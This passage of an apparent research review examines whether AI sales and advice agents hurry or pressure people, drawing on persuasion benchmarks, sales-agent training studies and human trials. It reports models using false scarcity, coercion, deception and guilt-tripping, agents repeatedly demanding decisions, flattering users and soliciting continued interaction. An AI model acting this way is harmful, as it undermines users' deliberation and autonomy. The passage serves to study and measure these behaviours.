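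The agent reads the transcript during a sales call and decides after 30, 60 and 90 seconds whether the salesperson should continue or hang up. It never speaks to the customer. A sale earns a reward of 1. The penalty for waiting equals what the salesperson would bring in, on average, by spending the same time on new calls. With the company's figures, the penalty for 30 seconds is about 0.0085 of a sale.

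Because a silent agent doesn't change what anyone says, Manzoor and colleagues could work out from recordings when it would have been best to end each call. With this cost on time, the best choice in hindsight was to stay on every call that ended in a sale and end every other call at the first opportunity. They trained a language model to imitate those choices from the transcript so far. This is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, but the cost on time still determines when the agent ends a call, because they used it to set how confident the model must be that the call will fail.

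Manzoor and colleagues tested the agent by replaying 2,438 other calls, which had produced 132 sales. A cautious version that could stop only at 60 or 90 seconds cut calling time by 36% and lost at most four sales. A version that could also stop at 30 seconds cut calling time by 54%. According to the abstract, it did so while "preserving nearly all sales", but the separate results for stronger and weaker salespeople add up to only 110 of the 132 sales. They estimate that new calls in the time saved would more than make up for the loss and raise total sales by 37%. In a campaign six months later, the same version would have kept 275 of 405 sales.

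The company can replace a lost buyer with another one, but the agent would have hung up on the 22 customers who would have bought a contract. At 30 seconds, the Spanish words for "who" and "tell me" were among those most strongly associated with a decision to stop, so a customer who begins by asking who is calling may lose the chance to hear the offer. In theory, a turn penalty encourages an agent to give up in this way. Most people whose calls the agent would cut short were never going to buy, though, and they would probably welcome a shorter sales call.

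Manzoor and colleagues did not measure pressure on customers or establish how salespeople would react to the agent. If salespeople knew that the agent might end a call after 30 seconds, they might push for a sign of interest before then. Replaying old calls cannot show whether they would.

They also tried a fixed time limit, ending every call that had not produced a sale by then. Every limit they tried led to fewer expected sales than the salespeople's own judgement. Successful calls take nearly four times as long as failed ones, so a limit short enough to save much time also cuts off buyers.

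The recordings also contain a natural experiment on human sellers. Calls made near the end of a shift were 94 seconds shorter on average, though the difference was statistically clear only for calls that had looked most promising after the first minute. Manzoor and colleagues take this as a sign that salespeople judge their chances poorly. But someone would have to read the transcripts to learn whether tired sellers gave up on promising customers or hurried them into agreeing. Customers who answer late in the day may also differ from those who answer earlier.

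Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Sell*, limited the agent's turns instead of penalizing time. Their agent bargains separately with three simulated buyers over three similar products, such as video recorders. It has seven turns in total and at most three with any one buyer, and each buyer buys at most one product. The reward is the profit margin the agent earns, as a share of what it would earn by selling everything at list price, regardless of the turn in which each sale happens. Breaking a rule, for example by quoting a price below cost, gives a reward of −1.

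The share of products sold fell during the first twenty training steps, although such a tight limit might be expected to make a seller accept whatever it can get. Liu and colleagues explain that the agent stopped accepting low opening offers before it had learned to make good counter-offers. The share then recovered to 64.7%, close to the 66.2% before training, while the agent's share of the available margin rose from 18% to 43%. Part of the dip may be due to how sales were counted, because the figures leave out conversations in which the agent broke a rule, and these fell from 43% of the total to about 1%, mostly in the first fifteen steps.

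The trained agent was also slower to settle than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task. GPT-5.4 sold 78% of the products but captured only 32% of the margin. Under this reward, an early sale at a low price is costly because it uses up a product and a buyer who might have paid more for something else. If Liu and colleagues had rewarded the number of sales instead, the same seven turns would have given the agent a strong incentive to accept low offers.

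The limit on turns did influence individual decisions. In one conversation, the trained agent asked $160 for a recorder and the buyer offered $140. The agent mentioned the risk of losing the sale and the messages it could save for the other two buyers in its written reasoning, and accepted. The buyer would have paid up to $147.60, so the agent gave up at most $7.60.

Liu and colleagues' six measures cover the reward, the share of products sold, the margin, broken rules and how well the agent matched products to buyers. They did not measure pressure on buyers or whether buyers got a good deal. The agent's patience did not help buyers, since it refused low offers in order to charge more. Liu and colleagues trained with only one turn limit, so their results cannot show whether a looser limit would have changed how the agent treats people.

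### What a test of pressure would need

Ma and colleagues provide good evidence that a discount can make an agent skip necessary work. In the experiments with simulated users and the sales studies, agents responded to a cost on time by using early turns better, proposing agreements sooner, making concessions or dropping slow customers. These results don't show whether agents also learn to press people, because none of the experiments counted how often an agent asked again after someone had hesitated, or checked its urgency claims against the facts.

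Researchers could reasonably start with Jiang and colleagues' negotiations. They could train the same agents with γ at 1 and at several lower values, then count the proposals each agent repeats after the other side has asked for time. Varying the turn limit would be at least as useful, since developers of language models commonly set γ to 1, as Fatemi and colleagues note.

Some of the simulated customers would have to hesitate, ask to compare prices, leave the conversation and come back later, so that the agent could earn a reward for letting them go. Their reactions to a second request for a decision would matter even more, because they determine whether pressing customers increases the agent's reward. Researchers would therefore need to base those reactions on records of real customers, or the experiment would mostly measure their assumptions about how people respond to being pushed.

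## Tests of whether language models press people to decide

Several research groups have tested how finished language models influence people's decisions. They give the model a single written request or have it converse with a simulated user. Then a person or, more often, another language model scores the transcript against a written definition of the behaviour being tested.

Researchers could test every company's model with the same hesitant phone customer, count how often each model asked her again to sign up, and repeat the test whenever a new model came out.

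Such a test shows how a model behaves but not which part of its training caused that behaviour. A released model has been through several kinds of training, and outsiders seldom know the discount factor or turn limit, if there was one. A pushy reply could come from a penalty for taking longer or from training on the ratings of people who like decisive answers. However, outsiders can change the model's instructions to find out how much its behaviour depends on the goal it has been given.

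### How the assigned goal changes the tactics

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built three persuasive agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One asked for donations to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money out of people by any means, without naming a cause. The third helped people choose a hotel in New York and gave certain hotels priority as "Featured". The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether a short lesson on how language models are trained makes people harder to persuade, but they also had GPT-4o label the agents' sentences by persuasion strategy.

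Appeals to scarcity made up 15% of the hotel agent's labelled sentences and 6.4% of those from the agent that solicited money. The donation agent's four main strategies did not include scarcity, and the least common of the four made up 7.1%. The donation agent therefore probably used scarcity much less than the hotel agent, but not necessarily less than the agent that solicited money.

All three agents ran on the same model, so the gap must come from the task rather than from differences in training, whether through the goal, the details of the instructions or what was on offer. Hotel rooms do sell out, so a hotel seller has a natural reason to warn about availability, while a children's charity needs money all year. The agent with the malicious goal also used scarcity less than half as often as the one with an ordinary commercial goal. A company that tested this model only as a fundraiser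 could easily miss how it would sell hotel rooms.

These labels are a rough guide to pressure. One of the researchers checked 210 of them and found 88% correct. The labels do not distinguish true claims about availability from false ones or show how often an agent repeated a request. One participant who refused to pay explained that "the agent kept repeating", and a count of scarcity appeals would not include that repetition.

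In *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the goal more systematically. Their test, PersuSafety, has 472 tasks with harmful aims, such as selling a dubious investment, and 100 ethically neutral ones. One language model tries to persuade another, usually for up to 15 turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scores the persuader on 15 unethical strategies, giving 0 if a strategy is absent, 1 if the evidence is unclear and 2 if the persuader plainly used it. Human checkers found 92.6% of its scores accurate.

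Two of the 15 strategies directly concern pressure to decide:

- **False scarcity** means inventing urgency or a shortage so that people decide quickly, without time to reflect or do research.
- **Pressure and coercion** means pushing or threatening someone into a decision that makes them uncomfortable.

A few other tactics can also cut deliberation short. Fear-mongering exaggerates a threat to get a decision, and information overload overwhelms a person with detail until they agree. The rest include deception, guilt, false claims of expertise and cutting people off from their friends.

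Liu and colleagues tested eight older models: two versions each of Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, along with Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B. Most relied mainly on deceptive information and manipulative emotional appeals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of the harmful tasks but used unethical strategies heavily in those it accepted. The researchers scored each model only on the tasks it accepted, so the scores cover different sets of tasks, and the set for a model that refuses often may be unusual.

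The persuaders used fewer unethical strategies when the goal was neutral. The score for deceptive information, which averaged 1.81 on the harmful tasks, fell the most. But scores rose when the persuader knew the target's weaknesses. On neutral tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77, and its score for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28. The score for emotional appeals from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, rose from 0.47 to 1.07.

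The prompt explains at least some of this. It gave the persuader the full list of strategies, with definitions, as methods it could use. It described the target's personality and told the persuader to choose strategies that suited the target's weaknesses. It also allowed the persuader to repeat its request after a refusal. The results therefore show that these models would use such tactics when offered them, which matters for any model that a company might instruct to sell. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model would think of the tactics itself.

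One experiment put the persuader, GPT-4o, under pressure by adding constraints to neutral tasks, such as a time limit, a penalty for poor performance or competing demands. Its average score across the unethical strategies rose from 0.24 to 0.29. The score rose from 0.22 to 0.32 with targets who disliked conflict, but stayed at 0.24 with anxious targets, whom the researchers had described as especially open to urgent offers.

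Of these tests, this one comes closest to penalizing the agent for taking time, and the change is in the direction that the theory of discounting and turn penalties would suggest. But the change is small on a scale that runs to 2, and Liu and colleagues give no margin of error. They also grouped time limits with the other constraints, so the time limit alone may have had no effect. Finally, the constraints were in the prompt, and a model told about a deadline may react differently from one trained with a turn limit.

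One of the sample conversations shows that a test can count deliberation as failure. The persuader must sell a retirement plan "today", and it eventually proposes setting up the plan that day to "secure your spot". The target is interested but wants more time to consider the options, and the transcript records this as a rejection. Jiang and colleagues' haggling task also had no separate outcome for a buyer who was still deciding.

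Simulated targets may also give in more easily than people. Fan and colleagues took their money-soliciting task from an OpenAI test in which one model asks another for money. In that test, GPT-4o was the model being asked, and it paid in up to 57% of conversations. Of the 34 people who did the task without the lesson on language models, 11 (32.4%) agreed to pay, and knowing that no real money would leave their accounts probably made it easier to agree. The comparison is loose because the persuader that reached 57% was GPT-4.5, while the people faced an agent that used GPT-4o, an older model. If simulated targets give in too easily, tests that use them will overestimate how well pressure works, and an agent trained on them could learn to rely on pressure.

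### Whether assistants leave the decision to the user

People who consult a general assistant may want it to decide for them. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests six behaviours that affect people's control over their own lives, including how models respond to such requests. In the "Defer Important Decisions" test, a user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says that they will act on the answer. The researchers assume that a model should not settle such a matter in one brief exchange.

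GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate requests from a set of instructions and examples, then rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, sorted them into 500 clusters by meaning and took the most typical request from each. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost points for each fault it had from a fixed list.

In early trials, the models consistently left the decision to the user. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore added reasons why the model should decide, such as the user's stress. This made the test hard enough to distinguish between the models, but it also means that the scores measure how well a model resists a user who argues for handing over the decision. The same models would probably leave the choice to the user more often if the user asked without giving such reasons.

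The 25 models averaged 39.2%. Anthropic's models averaged 59.5%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. The typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

OpenAI's models ranged from 48.8% for o3 to 3.5% for GPT-4.1 and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 mini. o3 was also the scorer, but favouritism towards its own replies is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave very similar scores on this test (an agreement of 0.927, where 1 is perfect). Much of the gap presumably comes from how OpenAI built these models, but they differ in too many ways to tell from this test which differences matter.

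A low score means that a model makes choices for people, which is different from hurrying them. Someone who asks whether to take a job and gets a firm yes can still think about it for a week. Each test is also a single request and reply, so it doesn't measure whether a model would press again after the user hesitates.

Another of the six tests, which relates more directly to haste, gives the model a question that lacks crucial information and checks whether the model asks for it, which would take an extra turn. The average score was 24.2%, and twelve of the older models scored below 10%. Four of the newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%, so they were less likely to rush to an answer.

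An older model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.9% on this test. Its score dropped when the researchers added almost anything to the request, including a word limit or an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. The word limit may therefore have lowered the score only because it was extra text, and not because a demand for brevity discourages questions.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models in longer conversations. They turned 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 criteria, each describing a helpful behaviour the model should show or a harmful one it should avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the transcripts. Across all criteria, the ten models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of conversations and avoided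 the harmful one in 53.1%. On criteria about the user's agency and purpose, the figures were 56.0% and 43.9%.

Two of the benchmarks are especially relevant to deliberation. One adapts HumanAgencyBench, and the other tests whether a model gives people the context, trade-offs and resources they need to judge for themselves, instead of prescribing a course of action. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each model passed.

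| Model | Agency: helpful behaviour shown | Agency: harmful behaviour avoided | Information: helpful behaviour shown | Information: harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 80 | 62 | 51 | 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79 | 56 | 53 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78 | 53 | 50 | 35 |
| Grok 4.6 | 77 | 61 | 49 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74 | 42 | 42 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73 | 47 | 43 | 29 |
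| Qwen3.8 27B | 72 | 47 | 44 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70 | 32 | 51 | 15 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65 | 30 | 47 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57 | 28 | 40 | 17 |

The models differ more in how often they avoid harmful behaviour than in how often they show helpful behaviour. Even the best model avoided the harmful behaviours in the information benchmark only about a third of the time. The last column is based on 48 conversations per model, so gaps of a few points mean little. xAI's models had the lowest average on "Defer Important Decisions" in 2025, while its Grok 4.6 scored near the top on avoiding harmful behaviour in the agency benchmark. The later criteria cover much more than life decisions, so these results don't show that xAI's models improved at leaving decisions to users.

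In one conversation, a simulated user was weighing a stable but stagnant job against an offer in another city that had better prospects but meant higher housing costs and less contact with family. GPT-5.6 Terra first suggested a way to compare the two and asked what the user could afford and how easily the move could be reversed. The user became frustrated and demanded a definite answer, and Terra replied, "Turn down this offer." When the user questioned the change, Terra admitted that it had been too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs, so a researcher who read only the final reply would have missed the lapse.

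Archiwaranguprok and colleagues instructed the simulated user to try to make the model fail and to change tactics if it resisted. Experts who read 86 of the conversations judged that the user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 61 of them. As the researchers point out, the pass rates therefore don't estimate how models behave in ordinary use.

Still, real users do ask for quick answers, sometimes because they face a deadline. In an example the researchers give, a learner choosing between a design course and a programming course stresses in the third turn that enrolment is about to close. To pass, the model has to invite the learner to weigh the options against their own interests, not just write a comparison. By that standard, the longer reply in the phone example might fail, even though it mentions the cheaper plan and tells the customer that the decision can wait. An assistant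 that gives people all the time and information they need can therefore still fail a criterion about reasoning.

The judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, is reasonably reliable. It agreed with the majority of outside experts on 83.3% of the conversations that several of them had reviewed. On criteria about intruding on users' planning, all ten models were judged to show the harmful behaviour in every conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to check the scoring rules before blaming the models for that result.

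### Keeping people in the conversation

An assistant can also interfere with deliberation by making it harder for people to leave the conversation, which a reward for every turn would in theory encourage. One of ImpactBench's criteria is that the model should not solicit further interaction or try to bring the user back. The pass rate was 1.7%, which corresponds to a single pass, since each criterion was tested in 60 conversations, six for each model.

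That result is striking, but it depends on what researchers count as soliciting further interaction. An assistant that ends its answer by offering to compare two more plans is doing so, and many customers would welcome the offer. Experts who reviewed a related criterion, on suggesting breaks or limits, asked for a clearer distinction between long, productive use and engagement that interferes with a person's wellbeing. The criterion behind this result also comes from a set about emotional dependence, so its scenarios may have little in common with buying a phone plan.

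An assistant can hurry people and prolong the conversation with the same sentence. "Shall I sign you up now?" presses the customer to decide and also invites another message. If she says she wants to think and the assistant asks again, the conversation gets longer, but she gets no more time to think on her own. A researcher who judged patience by the number of turns would therefore wrongly rate the assistant as patient.

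*DarkBench*, by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), tests chatbots for dark patterns, meaning designs or wording that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Its six categories are favouring the developer's own products, retaining users, flattering their opinions, posing as human, producing harmful content and quietly changing the meaning of a user's text. The user-retention test checks for attempts to build a false sense of friendship, which could make someone reluctant to leave. None of the categories covers false urgency or repeated demands for a decision, although countdown timers and low-stock warnings are familiar dark patterns in online shops.

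HumanAgencyBench's six behaviours also leave out urgency. PersuSafety tests urgency, but with older models that were given a list of suggested tactics that included false scarcity. None of these tests measures how often a current model with an ordinary sales goal asks again after a customer says she needs time.

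## Trials of people deciding with a conversational agent

Trials with people can show whether an agent's demands cause harm. The most detailed evidence comes from a trial of an agent that helped young adults think about their careers. The agent had nothing to sell, but its instructions required it to get decisions from them. The researchers kept every message.

### The career-reflection trial

Serena Soh and three colleagues randomly assigned young American adults to work through a four-day career programme either in conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o or in a written journal. The journal was an online survey that asked nearly identical questions in the same order. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) describes the trial and audits its conversations.

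On the first day, participants chose a career goal. Over the next three days, they picked an obstacle and a strategy for overcoming it, turned the strategy into three steps with timelines, and imagined their future selves and the people who could support them. They answered brief daily surveys, as well as questionnaires before and after the programme and again a month later.

Soh and colleagues ran the trial twice in 2025, first with 165 students and then with 277 people recruited online to match the US census on age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 277, 224 finished. In this national sample, people using the agent wrote about as much as people using the journal, roughly 1,400 words each, so the agent's users did not simply put in less effort.

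The daily surveys suggested that the programme helped in both formats, but by the end the two groups in the national sample differed slightly. The table gives the differences as standardized coefficients, where 0 means no difference and researchers usually consider values around 0.1 small.

| Outcome | Agent group compared with journal group |
|---|---|
| Exploring a chosen path in depth | −0.08 |
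| Identifying with a commitment | −0.07 |
| Making a commitment (two questionnaires) | −0.07 and −0.05 |
| Sense of purpose and meaning in life | −0.08 |
| Career doubt | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | +0.13 |

Whether these differences are bad for people is debatable. *The Ability to Manage Unexpected Events and the Vocational Identity* gives sample statements from the Italian version of one of the questionnaires, including "I doubt I will find a career that suits me" for doubt and "I will probably change my career goals" for flexibility. Someone of 25, the average age in the national sample, might be right to agree with the flexibility statement.

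The programme aimed to help people explore careers and commit to one, and the agent did slightly worse at this than a form that costs almost nothing to run. But the trial did not measure whether the agent's users chose less suitable careers or regretted their choices. Its closest measure to regret was doubt, on which the groups differed least.

### How the agent asked for decisions

To look for an explanation, Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 messages exchanged between the agent and 185 people in 687 sessions across both samples. All four researchers who ran the trial also worked on this audit, so they were examining their own agent.

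Nepal and colleagues marked each of the agent's messages for nine moves, such as asking an open question, praising, advising or challenging. In one of these, which they call a closure move or a decision demand, the agent asks the participant to settle on a single goal, obstacle, strategy or step. For example, it might ask which of the paths a participant has named seems the best fit. The request has the same form as a seller's, but the participant can say yes without spending money or signing anything.

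None of the nine moves is an urgency claim, so the audit can't show whether the agent also told people that time was short. In another experiment, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with help from either a neutral agent or one designed to manipulate them. Urgency was a rare tactic, at 3.0% in the financial conversations and 0.3% in the emotional ones, so the audit may have missed little.

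Two people independently coded the same 100 agent messages to test the scheme. Their agreement on decision demands, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, then coded demands in the full set. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.85, but only on messages where the two people had agreed, which were probably easier to code.

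In the national sample, the agent demanded a decision from each person an average of 10.1 times over about four sessions. Participants answered 1,145 demands, and 15.3% of their answers were not decisions. Some people combined the options, and others said they did not know. The agent almost always asked again.

In one exchange, the agent asked whether seeking advice or applying widely would work better for finding a better-paid job. The participant sensibly wanted to do both. The agent agreed that combining them could help, then asked which one the participant would realistically try first. The participant guessed asking for advice, "maybe next week". Another participant complained afterwards that the agent sometimes just rephrased its questions.

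When the agent asked again, 55% of exchanges ended in a commitment, and one in nine ended with the participant describing obstacles or frustration. Nepal and colleagues also rated how certain people sounded, from 1 (heavily hedged) to 5 (unqualified). Commitments made after the agent asked again averaged 3.82, compared with 4.31 for all decisions the agent had asked for and 4.35 for those people volunteered.

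Nepal and colleagues write that asking a second time led people to commit less firmly than waiting did. But the agent almost never waited after someone declined to choose, so they had few comparable cases of waiting. People who have just said they don't know would probably sound less certain than others whatever the agent did next.

The 55% figure suggests that an agent trained with a reward for each commitment would often be rewarded for asking a second time. It would receive the same reward for "I guess" as for a firm yes.

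### Whether the demands caused the doubt

Participants who received more decision demands reported more career doubt after the programme. Among the 107 people in the national sample with complete data, those who received one standard deviation more demands reported, on average, 0.25 standard deviations more doubt (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.36), after adjusting for age, gender and doubt before the programme.

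This was the only one of 32 associations between the agent's or participants' behaviour and later outcomes that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. It persisted when Nepal and colleagues accounted for the number of sessions, the time spent and the number of messages a person wrote. It fell to 0.13 when they left out the day of planning steps, which had the most demands. Among the students it was 0.10, which could easily be chance in a group of 51. The number of demands did not predict any outcome a month later.

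Nepal and colleagues also made 48 comparisons between a day's conversation and how the participant felt that evening, and found no reliable link in any of them. Before opening the final survey data, they had predicted that people who faced more demands would keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's advice, but the data confirmed neither prediction.

The agent was instructed not to validate everything automatically, yet it praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its messages. The share ranged from 24% for one participant to 73% for another. This flattery seemed a plausible cause of the doubt, and people who received more praise did report more doubt, but the link disappeared once Nepal and colleagues accounted for doubt before the programme. The agent had given more praise to people who were already doubtful. The amount of praise did not predict any outcome.

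Everyone received some praise, so the data can't show how people would fare with an agent that gave none. The praise count also includes brief openers such as "Great", and the coders couldn't judge whether the agent was endorsing a bad career choice.

Doubtful people could likewise have drawn more demands. Soh and colleagues randomly assigned people to the agent or the journal, but they did not randomise the number of demands. The agent asked again when someone failed to choose, so indecisive people received more demands. Adjusting for earlier doubt accounts only for the doubt people brought with them. A participant who realised on the first day that her chosen career did not suit her would hesitate more, receive more demands and report more doubt at the end, even if the demands had no effect on her.

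Nepal and colleagues calculated that, to explain the whole link, such a hidden factor would need to be associated with both the number of demands and later doubt by a risk ratio of about 2.6 each. That is a fairly strong association, but new indecision could plausibly be that closely tied to both.

The number of repeated demands, taken alone, had a weaker link with doubt (0.12), which was not statistically significant. This fits poorly with the theory that the agent's pressing caused the doubt, because people using the journal were also asked for each decision once, and the agent differed by asking again. It fits equally poorly with the theory that hesitant people merely triggered more demands, since their hesitation should show up most clearly in the repeats. With only 175 repeats among 122 people, the data may be too thin to decide between the two theories.

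Even if the demands did cause doubt, they would not explain most of the trial's results. People who received more demands reported slightly more commitment, although that link was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Nepal and colleagues conclude that something common to all the conversations, such as having to answer to what feels like another person, must account for the other differences. They present the demands as the best-supported explanation for the doubt, but not a proven one, and call for an experiment, which could randomly assign people either to an agent that accepts "I'm not sure" or to one that asks again.

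Another trial suggests that career conversations with an agent don't necessarily weaken commitment. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to set goals by talking to a career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, by answering a written questionnaire on similar topics, or by simply entering their goals. The 323 people in the final analysis reported their progress two weeks later.

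The coach's users had made more progress than people who received no help, by about a third of a standard deviation, but not significantly more than those who answered the questionnaire. They felt more accountable for their goals than the questionnaire group, by 0.43 standard deviations. Commitment to the goals did not differ significantly between the groups, so there was no sign that feeling answerable to the coach made people less committed.

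The two trials are not directly comparable because Schimpf and colleagues asked about commitment to particular goals, while Soh and colleagues asked about commitment to a career. The coach in the Schimpf trial also had instructions not to force goals on people, and about 40% of the goals its users set were unrelated to their careers, compared with 11% in the questionnaire group. An agent that lets people change the subject may feel less insistent, but Schimpf and colleagues did not count how often their coach asked for a decision.

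### A target that shows in the transcript

The career agent demanded decisions because it was instructed, in each activity, to get the participant to settle on a goal, an obstacle, a strategy or a set of steps. For the national sample, it was also instructed to keep the conversation moving and not to linger on one topic. Soh and colleagues did not train the agent or vary a discount factor, so the trial doesn't show whether penalizing time in training makes an agent hasty. It is evidence about how people respond to an agent that seeks a decision, whatever the reason.

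The trial also shows which instructions an agent tends to follow. Soh and colleagues rewrote the instructions between the two samples, and Nepal and colleagues checked the agent's behaviour against each version.

| Instruction | Sample | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | National | Complied in 72% of messages |
| Use a set procedure to end the session | Both | Complied in 97–98% of sessions |
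| Ask one question at a time | Students | Asked several in 39% of messages |
| Get at least fifteen responses per session | Students | Reached fifteen in 7% of sessions |
| Don't automatically validate everything | National | Praised or reassured in 52% of messages |
| Ask gently challenging questions | National | Challenged in 1.2% of messages |

Nepal and colleagues emphasise that the agent followed only rules that a reader could check by counting. It did not follow all such rules, since it often broke the one about single questions and almost always missed the target of fifteen responses. The challenge rate was about 1% in both samples, although only the later instructions called for challenges. The two human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge, but challenges were so rare that this hardly affects the conclusion.

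The agent needed a decision before it could move to the next part of the programme, and decisions are much easier to see in a transcript than whether a person has finished thinking. The conversations went well by the usual measures. Participants sounded slightly more certain at the end of a session than at the start (4.32 against 4.11), and even the repeated demands usually produced a commitment. The link with doubt appeared only when the researchers surveyed people after the programme.

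A company that scored its sales agent from transcripts could make the same mistake, because its software would record the customer's agreement but not her doubts the following week. Nepal and colleagues propose limiting how often an agent may ask for a decision, which software can check as easily as it checks for a sale.

### Helping people think without asking them to decide

In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that asks questions about a major personal decision but never asks the person to make it. They recruited 128 people facing a choice such as whether to leave a job, buy a home or get married. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone, then talked to one of two agents for at least ten turns.

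The experimental agent, Reflecti-Mate, keeps a record of what the person has considered. It sorts thoughts into three main categories: internal ones such as feelings and values, external ones such as money or other people's needs, and past experiences. It then adds up how much attention each category has received:

attention = number of thoughts + number of supporting details

If someone thinking of moving to a new city mentions three feelings, gives two reasons for them, and mentions the rent without elaborating, the internal category scores 5, the external category 1 and past experience 0. The agent might ask whether she has moved before, to broaden her thinking, or ask more about the rent, to deepen it. It chooses between these two kinds of question with a set probability. If the person says little when asked about a thought, the agent becomes less likely to return to it, whereas the career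 agent usually asked hesitant people again.

The comparison agent used the same language model, Microsoft's Phi-4, and had instructions to broaden and deepen people's thinking, but it kept no such record. Of the people who used Reflecti-Mate, 72% agreed that its questions helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of the comparison group. Similar shares of the two groups, 72% and 79%, said the questions helped them elaborate on their thoughts.

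Tarvirdians and colleagues also counted words that they associated with different kinds of thinking. People who talked to the comparison agent mostly used analytical language, while Reflecti-Mate's users used a more even mix of analytical, emotional and intuitive language. One would partly expect this, because Reflecti-Mate asked people about their gut feelings and past experiences, and the researchers counted past-tense verbs as a sign of intuition. Reflecti-Mate's scripted questions could also have affected the ratings, because some used the words "gut" and "heart", which appeared in the statement that people rated.

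Both agents declined to give advice, and ten people across the two groups said they had expected some or were frustrated that the agent only asked questions. More questions may annoy someone who has already thought hard about a choice. Participants typically rated the clarity of their decision at 4 out of 5 before they began, so many may have been in this position. Tarvirdians and colleagues suggest letting users switch between questions and advice, though they worry that advice given too early could reduce people's control over important decisions.

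The experiment included no follow-up on what participants decided or whether they were satisfied. Neither agent pressed anyone for a decision, so the experiment can't show how much people gain when an agent stops pressing them. It does show that an agent can hold a useful conversation about a decision without asking the person to make it.

### Slower replies

An assistant can also give people time by taking longer to answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether this changes how people behave. They randomly assigned American adults who regularly used AI assistants to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of each reply from GPT-4o, after which the text appeared at the same speed for everyone. The analysis covers 240 people.

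Each person completed three tasks of one type. Creation tasks included writing a slogan and filling a gap in an article. Advice tasks included helping a colleague who struggled to focus at home and finding what was missing from a memo that compared a promotion with a job offer. Participants could send the assistant as many messages as they liked before submitting their answers.

The delay had no detectable effect on how many messages people sent or how often they copied the assistant's text. The type of task mattered more, with people sending an average of 6.2 new requests in creation tasks and 5.1 in advice tasks. Ratings of how hurried the work felt also did not differ significantly between the delays.

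People judged the replies differently depending on the delay, although the same model wrote them all. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the replies' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after two seconds, 6.09 after nine and 6.11 after twenty. They found replies more useful after nine seconds than after two (6.44 against 6.19), but not significantly more useful after twenty seconds than after two. Trust was similar at all three delays.

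The delays in Tan and colleagues' study mostly changed how people saw the assistant and rarely gave them time to think. When asked how the delay affected them, about 45% of the 140 people who had noticed one said it made little or no difference, and 31% thought the assistant was thinking or processing. Only five people, all with the nine-second delay, said they had used the wait productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next request. A few others put more into each message to avoid waiting again.

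Delaying a reply also doesn't leave the decision open. The phone company's assistant could wait twenty seconds before asking the customer to sign up and ask again if she hesitated, or it could tell her within two seconds that her current plan continues and she can decide next week. Because a discount factor or turn penalty depends on the number of turns, not seconds, a company could slow every reply without reducing the agent's reward or its incentive to press for a decision.

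A slow reply may make people more willing to accept an assistant's recommendations. In interviews and comments from *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who saw a chatbot's thinking took the time it spent as a sign of effort. When the chatbot presented itself as an expert, they reported trusting and accepting its suggestions more. People do not always interpret delays this way. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) contrasts the idea that slowness suggests care with the idea that speed suggests competence, and cites evidence that people give algorithms little credit for slow predictions because they assume prediction is easy for a machine.

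Tan and colleagues think it is ethically problematic to delay replies only to make an assistant look thoughtful, since users can't tell how long the computation took. They suggest that designers who slow replies on purpose should explain this to users or let them control the pace.

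## Experiments on time-limited offers and sales pressure

Economists have studied one way salespeople hurry buyers, the time-limited offer, in laboratory experiments. The seller withdraws such an offer unless the buyer accepts it within a short time. For example, a doorstep seller might claim to be in the area only today, or a telephone seller might offer a price that lasts only until the customer hangs up.

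There are two main explanations of why a "today only" offer works. The deadline may make people think less clearly, so that they overlook the cancellation terms or mistake an ordinary price for a bargain. It may also stop them from comparing offers, which economists call search deterrence. A customer who has to answer before she can look at a rival's prices may accept even if she is thinking clearly, because refusing means giving up a known offer for an unknown one.

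An assistant can help by slowing down and explaining the offer if the problem is poor thinking. But if customers can't compare the offer with others because it ends with the conversation, they would still have to choose without knowing what else was available, even after twenty turns of explanation.

### How a deadline deters comparison

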